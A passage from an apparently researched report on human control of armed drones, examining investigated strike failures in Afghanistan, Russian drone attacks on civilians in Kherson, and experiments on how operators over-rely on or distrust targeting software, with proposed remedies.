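| Perception | Nobody notices a child in the picture | A sharper picture, more time or a second viewer |
| Interpretation | A viewer sees a man loading a car and takes him for a bomber | Someone whose job is to look for innocent explanations |
| Communication | A viewer notices a child, but the commander never hears about it | Direct contact between the viewer and the person who decides |
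| Intent | An operator recognises a civilian and attacks anyway | Lawful orders, discipline and prosecution |

A better camera helps mainly with perception. Official investigators have examined two American strikes in Afghanistan and a long series of Russian drone attacks in Ukraine, and most of the failures they described were not failures of perception.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops began an operation in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan. From a base in Nevada, the crew of a Predator, a large American drone, watched three vehicles and concluded that they carried insurgents rushing to attack the troops. Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets at the convoy. It was carrying 30 civilians, and the strike killed up to 23 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command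 posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The passengers came from poor villages in neighbouring Daikundi province, as Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* recounts.

The Americans had several hours to find out who was in the vehicles. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the crew of a supporting gunship warned at 5.31 a.m. that they were low on fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless they had something to attack. The ground commander kept waiting, and the helicopters attacked later. Investigators credited him with "tactical patience", so haste alone does not explain the mistake.

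Major General Timothy McHale, who led that investigation, found that the order to attack relied on inaccurate information from the Predator crew and on poor analysis by commanders, CTV News reported. According to the military's summary, published by DVIDS, the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were travelling or what they were likely to do next.

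Aerial video usually shows where a vehicle is and which way it is heading, even when the picture is too coarse to show who is inside. The commander's confusion about the route therefore seems to have come more from poor communication or analysis than from poor video. Command posts in Afghanistan should have given him evidence that the convoy was not a threat, but they failed to analyse the situation properly.

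The Predator crew also ignored or played down information that the convoy might not be an attacking force. They then reported their misleading interpretation to the commander, who had no good way to check it. In a statement, the US Air Force (2010) also mentioned differences in experience among the people involved. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers and ordered a review of training.

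### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, the youngest of them two years old. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghan civilians. The drone strike targeted Zemari Ahmadi, an Afghan who worked for an American aid organisation. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists three of his children among the dead.

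American forces watched Ahmadi from the air for eight hours. From his movements, a strike cell in Qatar, the team responsible for the attack, came to believe that he was an Islamic State bomber threatening the airport. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team made a series of assumptions over those eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had been directly involved.

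Said attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence by any individual. He called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He also pointed to the heightened sense of threat after the airport bombing (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

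There was also an error of perception. The video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. That would normally be enough time to call off an attack. The Washington Times (2021) reports that Said told reporters the analysts could easily have missed the child. He had reviewed the same data over several weeks, while the strike team had to assess it and decide within hours.

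Outsiders cannot easily judge how reasonable the team's mistake was, because the full report is classified. The Intercept (2021) argues that the strike showed how weak the evidence behind such attacks can be. Said stressed that the people involved sincerely believed they were acting against a threat. Both accounts can be true, since the team could have sincerely believed this on weak evidence.

### How more watching can strengthen a mistake

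Eight hours of surveillance should usually produce a better judgement than eight minutes if the viewers weigh each new observation fairly. But most of what a person does during a day fits several explanations. An aid worker and a bomber might both visit an office, load containers into a car and drive home by an indirect route.

Suppose a team starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a man is a bomber, a probability of about 9%. Every hour he does something that a bomber and an innocent man are equally likely to do. These acts are not evidence either way, so the odds should not change. But if the team thinks a bomber is 1.5 times as likely as an innocent man to do each one, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 every hour. After eight hours the odds are 1.5⁸ ÷ 10, or about 2.6 to 1, and the team thinks there is a 72% chance that he is a bomber.

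A slight bias can lead to a wrongful strike because the errors compound, even if nobody ignores a blatant sign of innocence or invents a sign of guilt. Adding more viewers may not help if they hear the first interpretation before they look at the screen. If ten people agree that a car belongs to a bomber after being told so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

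A team could reduce this bias by asking, for each observation, how often an innocent person would do the same thing. It could also have someone watch the video without knowing whom the others suspect. Neither step is easy when people fear another bombing within hours, and the team cannot account for an innocent explanation that none of its members thinks of.

### What applies to small attack drones

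The Afghan cases don't show how often a Switchblade operator would make the same mistakes, because large surveillance drones differ too much from loitering munitions. The Kabul team watched for eight hours, while an original Switchblade 600 has only eight minutes left after a 60 km flight. The team also had far more people than a Switchblade crew of one or two soldiers. The cases do show that a team with plenty of time and staff can still misinterpret what it sees.

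With less time, a small crew has fewer chances to draw a false conclusion from ambiguous details. In the example above, one misread act would raise the estimate only from 9% to 13%. But a soldier seldom launches an expendable weapon when the initial suspicion is that low. Someone has usually reported enemy vehicles in the area, so the operator starts by expecting to find them. The operator also has less time to notice a detail that contradicts the report.

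Communication errors should be less common when the person watching the video also makes the decision, because no message has to pass from Nevada to a commander in Afghanistan. But a handover between crews reintroduces the risk of such errors, and a soldier working alone has no colleague to point out a child at the edge of the screen.

### Kherson from 2024

UN investigators found that Russian drone operators in the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson could see that they were attacking civilians. The Dnipro river has separated the two armies there since Ukraine retook the city in November 2022. From July 2024, Russian operators on the far bank attacked people walking, cycling, driving and waiting for buses.

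The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025) presents evidence from 91 interviews and more than 300 videos. Investigators worked out where 124 of the videos were filmed. In the cases they examined, they identified no soldiers or military equipment near the targets, who were visibly civilian. Most of the attacks took place in daylight.

Many of the videos came from the attacking drones' cameras. Russian Telegram channels linked to the military units had posted them, often with music and threats. The footage shows drones following people before dropping explosives on them. In some attacks on cars, the operators waited until the car stopped and the passengers opened the doors. The Commission concluded that the crews had committed a war crime by intentionally attacking civilians. It also concluded that the killings were part of a coordinated state policy and were crimes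 against humanity.

One survivor's account shows that an operator can learn a lot about a person from live video and still attack. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, a separate body from the Commission, recorded the account in *Deadly Drones* (2025). In October 2024, a 68-year-old man and his wife were driving back from buying vegetables in Antonivka, a settlement beside Kherson, when he saw a drone following them. He stopped and got out. He pulled at his grey hair to show the operator his age, then raised his hands to show that he was unarmed, but the operator dropped a shell on him.

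Most of the drones in these attacks dropped their explosives and could fly home to be used again. If their operators had held fire, they would have kept both the drone and the explosive, so they did not need to attack to avoid wasting a weapon.

Posts on the Telegram channels declared that any vehicle in a "red zone" was a legitimate target. A crew that follows such a rule has a reason to attack a vehicle it recognises as a passenger bus. Better cameras or more practice at identification would only make its attacks more accurate. Some crews reportedly dropped munitions through the roof ventilation window of a moving bus.

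The Monitoring Mission was more cautious about intent nationwide. It found that some incidents might amount to deliberate attacks on civilians, and that in others operators had not done enough to check their targets. Footage from Kherson showed crews scanning wide areas and, in some cases, apparently attacking the first moving vehicle they saw. An operator who does that may attack a civilian without knowing it, having made little effort to check who is driving.

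In October, the Commission's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) documented the same pattern along more than 300 km of the Dnipro, up from 100 km in May. Drones often hovered over an area for long periods before attacking, which gave their crews time to see that the people below were gardening, parking or taking out rubbish. In an interview for Euromaidan Press's *UN traces Kherson's "human safari" up the chain of command* (2025), the Commission's chair, Erik Møse, explained how investigators traced the chain of command from the drone operators to the Kremlin.

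### Russia's response and the limits of the evidence

Russia does not recognise the Commission and did not answer 35 written requests for access, information and meetings. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries*. Russian officials have accused Ukraine of similar drone attacks in occupied territory. The Commission could not finish investigating those claims because it had no access to the area, feared for witnesses' safety and received no answers from Moscow.

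The evidence is more complete for one side of the river than the other. No footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied or Russian territory had been made public, so the Monitoring Mission had none to review. The Russian videos are also a selective sample, because the people who posted them wanted to frighten residents and had no reason to include attacks that a crew called off. The clips can show what operators saw in particular attacks, but not how often operators attacked civilians or held fire.

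### How many civilians short-range drones kill

The Monitoring Mission counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. More than half of these casualties were in Kherson region. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians in the first half of 2026, 200 more than in the same months of 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *FN melder om kraftig økning i sivile tap i Ukraina* (2026).

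| Month in 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 64 | 539 | 603 |
| July | 111 | 710 | 821 |
| September | Not given separately | Not given separately | 562 |
| October | 68 | 380 | 448 |

These UN figures cover all of Ukraine, and the monitors treat them as minimums. They appear in United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026), EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) and the Bulgarian article *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). July's total was the highest for this type of weapon since the full-scale invasion began, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

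The Insider's *2026 is already the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians* (2026) reports that all types of weapons killed 16 civilians and injured 202 in Kherson region in September, and killed 6 and injured 105 in October. A temporary ceasefire around the town of Oleshky may explain part of the drop, so the drop is not evidence that operators had become more careful.

By May 2026, drones had killed 287 civilians and injured 2,549 in the parts of Kherson region that Ukraine has retaken, according to a longer-running count by Ukrainian prosecutors reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders increasingly use short-range drones against civilians, 127 killed in Kherson alone* (2026). The prosecutors work for one of the warring states, and their method may differ from the UN's, but the scale is consistent with the UN's findings.

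Armies outside Ukraine also attack from the air without checking carefully. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) is a study of several conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council. In the foreword, Jan Egeland writes that drones have become the leading cause of civilian deaths in some of these conflicts, and that forces carry out strikes "without rigorous target verification".

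### The case for live control

Live video lets an operator discover that a target has changed, so the evidence above doesn't show that civilians would be safer if nobody watched. A drone flying to stored coordinates can only aim for that location, even if the target has moved. During a Switchblade 600's 32-minute flight to a target 60 km away, someone walking at 5 km/h could cover about 2.7 km, and a vehicle could leave the area altogether. A crew with a working link can check the target again on arrival. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the drones reportedly flew without a radio link, so no one could do this.

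Live control also lets an army use a small warhead against one vehicle instead of shelling the whole street. This should reduce harm to bystanders when the vehicle is a military target. If the operator has chosen a family car, the same accuracy makes the family more likely to die.

Casualty totals cannot show whether drones with live video are safer than unguided weapons. In October 2026, short-range drones caused 448 civilian casualties in Ukraine, and glide bombs, which are large winged bombs that aircraft release from a distance, caused 423. These totals are a poor guide to the risk from a single attack because the two weapons carry very different amounts of explosive, and armies use them in different numbers and places.

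A fair comparison would also need the number of attacks and the kind of target. In August 2024, the governor of Kherson province gave a rare count of attacks, saying that Russian forces had attacked the region with drones about 3,300 times in 30 days. He reported 7 people killed and 112 injured. If drones caused all of those casualties, there was about one casualty for every 28 attacks. But he did not separate attacks on soldiers from attacks on civilians, or give an equivalent rate for artillery.

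In its one comparison of weapons with and without live video, the Monitoring Mission found that men made up about two-thirds of civilian casualties from short-range drones, compared with 50–55% from other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors suggested that operators might be assuming that men are soldiers. If so, live video can introduce an error that unguided shelling cannot, because it lets operators select people by sex.

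The difference has other possible explanations. Drones often hit people outdoors and in vehicles, while a shell or bomb can kill a family inside a house. If men spend more time driving or working outside near the front, they would be overrepresented among drone casualties even if operators ignored sex. The drone figure also covers the whole country, while the monitors gave the comparison only for Kherson. The difference is a reason to investigate how operators choose targets, but it cannot show how many of them make this assumption.

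### Why aborted strikes are hard to count

The main benefit of live control would be that operators could call off wrongful attacks. In the NORDA Dynamics test, a pilot steered a drone away from an SUV just before impact, so a late abort is physically possible. Army footage of a crew breaking off a real attack because civilians have appeared is better evidence, since the crew had a live weapon and something to lose. But the army chooses which clips to publish, and it has little reason to publish footage of crews reacting too late.

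Such cases are hard to count because a wrongful strike leaves evidence that an aborted one does not. After a strike there are bodies, wreckage, witnesses and relatives who demand an explanation. McHale and Said investigated because people had died. If the Kabul team had noticed the child and held fire, Ahmadi's family might never have learned that anyone was planning an attack.

This makes it impossible to calculate from known disasters how often operators prevent them. The share of mistaken attacks that live control stops is

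share stopped = A ÷ (A + W)

where A is the number of mistaken attacks that operators abort in time and W is the number they carry out. Suppose investigators find ten wrongful strikes. If crews aborted ten others, live control stopped half of the mistakes. If they aborted 990, it stopped 99%. The ten disasters would look the same to investigators in either case.

Even a complete log of wave-offs would not give A directly. An operator might wave off because the tracker lost the target, the battery was low or a more valuable vehicle appeared. Other operators decide against an attack before marking a target, so there is no abort command to log. An operator who waves off because someone looks like a civilian may also be mistaken and spare an enemy soldier.

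A person spared once may still be attacked later. The Uruzgan gunship did not attack the convoy after its fuel warning, which a simple count might have recorded as restraint, but helicopters later hit the same vehicles. For a loitering munition that can resume its attack after a wave-off, a useful record would have to follow the target until the drone had landed, crashed or exploded.

An army could collect much of this evidence. It could save the video from every flight, ask operators to give a reason whenever they broke off an attack, and have reviewers who did not know the outcome judge a random sample of strikes and aborted attacks. The reviewers would sometimes disagree about who was in the video, but they could at least estimate how often operators stopped a mistaken attack, let one proceed, or called off a lawful one.

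## Do operators correct a machine that is wrong?

An operator can call off a mistaken attack only after noticing the mistake. When software proposes the target, as the Switchblade 600 Block 2's target recognition might, the operator must also notice the software's errors. "Automation bias" is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

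The bias leads to two kinds of error. Operators make an error of commission when they attack a farm truck because the software labelled it "military", and an error of omission when they overlook something because the software gave no alert. If the software fails to detect a tank, the army may lose a target. If it draws a box around a truck but none around the children behind it, the operator may assume that nobody else is there.

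*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who find a target that the software has marked may stop searching, or assume that the software has found all the others. According to War on the Rocks (2026), some systems filter out the alternatives and show a commander a single "best" target. The commander can reject that target but cannot compare it with the alternatives.

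People can also ignore good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

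### How many wrong flags there are to catch

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 vehicles, of which 10 are military. The software flags 95% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 4.5 civilian ones, so 32% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The share is this high, despite the 5% error rate, because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones nine to one.

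If the operator then rejects half of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, 2.25 of the 11.75 approved targets, or 19%, are still civilian vehicles. The table shows how much the result depends on where the drone is flying, with the same software and operator.

| Military vehicles per 100 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Civilian share of flags | Civilian share after the operator rejects half of the wrong flags |
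|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% | 72% |

An operator who learned to trust the software on a supply route full of army trucks would trust it far too much on a road into a town. The operator would have to reject about eight of every nine wrong flags to bring the civilian share down to 5% in the middle case.

Being more suspicious of every flag would not lower the share of approved targets that are civilian. An operator who rejected half of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones would approve, on average, 4.75 military vehicles and 2.25 civilian ones. Fewer civilians would die than if the operator approved everything, but 32% of the approved targets would still be civilian. That share falls only if the operator can tell wrong flags from correct ones.

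Recognizing the software's mistakes may be harder than telling an ordinary civilian vehicle from a military one, because the civilian vehicles it misidentifies probably include many that look military from the air, such as a flatbed truck carrying a long pipe.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, Scientific Reports, 2024) describes two experiments that tested how readily people abandon their own judgement of a target. The experiments simulated drone missions over 12 places.

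At each place, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds apiece. Four had a tick, which meant enemies, and four had a tilde, which meant civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile.

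To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs.

In the first experiment, university students sat with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. In the second, American adults recruited online saw one of three robots on a screen.

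| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

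After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants were less accurate than a coin toss. The loss in accuracy over the whole mission was smaller, because the robot disagreed only half the time and people almost never changed an answer it agreed with. In the student experiment, overall accuracy would have fallen by about nine percentage points, to 63%.

The robot's human features made little difference. Online participants reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. The text box is closer to the label a drone operator sees on a tablet.

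Confidence mattered more. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Participants in both experiments were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which would give civilians some protection.

The main limit of these experiments is that the participants were not trained operators. Holbrook and colleagues also write that the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. It tested memory for a symbol that had disappeared, so participants who doubted the robot could not look again, as a drone operator who doubts a vehicle's label often can.

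Taking the advice was also more reasonable than the results suggest. The participants received no feedback, so they could not easily discover that the robot was guessing. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, a student who always obeyed it would have beaten the 72% that students managed alone. The experiments therefore show how much harm a bad adviser can do, but not whether people do worse with a good one. They also cannot show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues, because no participant had a human adviser.

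### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared human and machine advisers in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

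People changed their answer most often for the human when the adviser had been extensively tested, but most often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore be riskier than a minimal one, though the differences are only a few percentage points.

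Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The average participant also did barely better than guessing, with 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds (53%, against 50% for guessing between two options). Someone who is guessing loses little by following even a bad adviser, so the survey is weak evidence about skilled observers.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the cadets changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

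Those percentages also include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they could not show this. The cadets had volunteered, and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

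Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion the much more common fault. This figure is probably too high, because the 516 cadet rounds in the analysis nearly equal the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser. They therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

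The cadet study measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. It could not show whether a lack of advice from the software would lead cadets to miss something, because participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

"Black Box Warfare", a larger study, found no automation bias. The researchers built a replica of a real AI system for military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

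One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest for strikes likely to harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

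The result is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to software. But the reported measure is how often people approved strikes, and a lower approval rate doesn't show that they rejected the mistaken ones. As in the example of the 100 vehicles, someone who rejects correct and incorrect flags at the same rate will attack fewer civilians without choosing targets any more accurately.

In real operations in Gaza, by contrast, many operators reportedly approved the suggestions of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. A passage from the study, quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's post, mentions these reports. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If commanders have already decided how much error to tolerate,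 an operator who approves a doubtful target may be following policy.

Labels may also have little effect when the operator can see well. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report experiments from 2024 for the Australian Army Research Centre in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in straightforward scenes, where people trusted their own eyes.

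People's own accounts also suggest that they are cautious about machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is weaker evidence, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

These studies used different tasks and measures, and none repeated Holbrook's experiment with trained operators, but they are consistent with the idea that people lean on software most when they are unsure. Holbrook's participants were trying to remember a symbol they had glimpsed, while the Australian participants could see the scene. A drone operator is most likely to be unsure at long range, in fog or when the video is blurred. The software works from the same poor picture, so operators may rely on it most in the conditions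 where it makes the most errors.

### What happened with the Patriot in 2003

Time pressure is another reason people rely on machines. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an experiment from Mary Cummings's research on aids for planning missile strikes, found that people used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time. Their overall approach to the problem did not change significantly, so using the automation more did not mean handing the task over to it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that such aids are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems concerning automation and accountability.

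On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radar missile flying directly at it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no response. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. The crew fired and shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen.

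American investigators found that the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they concluded the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry put more blame on the system. It judged that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too loose, and noted that crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the Patriot. The board believed the computer would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited.

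Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The following week, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy jet. Friendly aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's engagements in the campaign.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust it. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes an Army Research Laboratory assessment that faulted both crews for misusing the automation and designers for automating functions without considering how that would affect human performance. CNAS (2017) also found a complex mix of human and machine failures.

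The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they might die if they waited, whereas an attack drone's operator sits some distance away and can usually have the drone circle again. But a low battery, jamming or a target about to drive off can still pressure the operator to accept the software's answer.

### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants in Holbrook's study did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The step may have helped somewhat, but there was no comparison group that saw the robot's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to reason more carefully reduced overtrust in AI.

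An army could make the operator's recorded judgement more useful by requiring another look at the object whenever the operator and the software disagree, since Holbrook's participants had to answer again without new evidence. The software could also mark where an object is but hide its label until the operator has entered one, which would preserve most of the time saved on searching.

A second approach is to show the operator how uncertain the software is. General warnings seem to do little, as Holbrook's participants trusted a robot that had told them it could make mistakes. The West Point cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality, changing their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The comparison group from the public barely distinguished between the two.

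More detailed explanations are not always safer. In the Israeli study, extra detail made participants as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by human officers, which is an improvement only if the software deserved that trust. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

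A confidence score can also become inaccurate when the drone moves to an area with a different share of military vehicles. Suppose that where half of the vehicles are military, 70% of those given a score of 70% really are military. Where only one vehicle in ten is military, about 21% of vehicles with that score would be, if the software otherwise performs the same. Either the software would have to adjust its scores for the new area, or the operator would have to do it mentally.

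Training operators on the machine's failures might teach them when to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Highly reliable software gives operators little practice at catching mistakes, so instructors would have to provide it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards to ensure users understand a system's limits, but also notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

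A training course that showed only absurd errors could teach soldiers to ignore good advice. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an aid after it made mistakes on easy targets, even though it performed perfectly on difficult ones. Trainees probably need to see convincing mistakes alongside correct answers, in roughly the proportions they will meet in the field. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because neither the cadet study nor the Israeli one compared soldiers with and without such training.

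The fourth remedy is a second reviewer. In the 100-vehicle example, if two people each independently catch half of the wrong flags, about 1.1 civilian vehicles remain and the civilian share of approved targets falls from 19% to 11%. If the second person misses the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 19%.

Several reviewers can make the same mistake. The US Navy jet was lost in 2003 after operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A second reviewer is more likely to catch an error if they have a different source of information, such as another drone's camera, and haven't heard the first reviewer's answer.

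### Would a tired operator do better alone?

A high rate of automation bias is not enough reason to reject the software, because a person who sometimes fails to correct it may still make fewer mistakes with it than without it. Suppose a tired operator working alone recognises 7 of the 10 military vehicles and mistakes 10% of the 90 civilian ones for military. Of the 16 targets the operator would approve, 9 (56%) would be civilian. With the software, the operator in the earlier example approves 2.25 civilian vehicles and all 9.5 of the military vehicles flagged. These figures are invented.

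Smith and colleagues came close to testing this with 36 active-duty American military personnel trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four search sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions, imperfect software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle.

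When tired, they detected targets with the software about as accurately as when alert, but their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. A tired drone operator with the same problem might still identify most targets correctly, but would be less able to tell which decisions needed checking.

The study cannot show whether the software prevented a decline, because participants worked without it only once, at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day, when they were alert. These trained searchers might have done much worse unaided in the middle of the night, or they might have coped.

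A better test would have the same operators work both rested and tired, with and without the software in each state. They would watch realistic drone video with as many civilian vehicles as they would see in the field. The software would make its usual mistakes, including failing to mark people near a target. Researchers would count the civilian vehicles that operators approved as targets, the bystanders they overlooked and the military vehicles they missed.

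The researchers should also run the software by itself on the same video. If it approved 4.5 civilian vehicles alone and 4.4 with an operator, the operator would add almost no protection, even if the two together did better than a tired person working alone.

The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. To illustrate how much the scale could change, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. In the example of the tired operator, the software cuts the number of civilian vehicles approved from 9 to 2.25 for every 100 that the drone passes. If it also lets the army examine five times as many vehicles, the total rises to about 11, more than the 9 that the operator would have approved alone.

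## How many drones can one operator oversee?

An operator has more decisions to make when software flags more targets or when there are more drones to oversee. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, put one pilot in charge of a five-bomber raid to save manpower. Whether that pilot can control five attacks as well as one depends mainly on how long each decision takes and what the other drones do in the meantime.

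### From flying one drone to supervising several

Most drones still need at least one person each. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the operator's work into three nested tasks. The innermost is keeping the aircraft stable, and the next is steering it along a route and around threats. The outermost is managing the mission, which includes watching the sensors and deciding what to attack. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the mission. Automating the two inner tasks lets one person supervise several drones, but that person still decides what to attack.

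One operator can already control a group of Ukrainian cargo drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and software plots routes for the whole group and prevents collisions. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

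Someone has to judge the target in the final minutes of an attack drone's flight, and automating the flight does not shorten that judgement. If checking a target takes a minute, one person can approve at most 60 targets an hour, however many drones are in the air. Five drones sent at the same bunker need only one identification, so the workload depends more on the number of targets than on the number of drones.

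### The fan-out estimate

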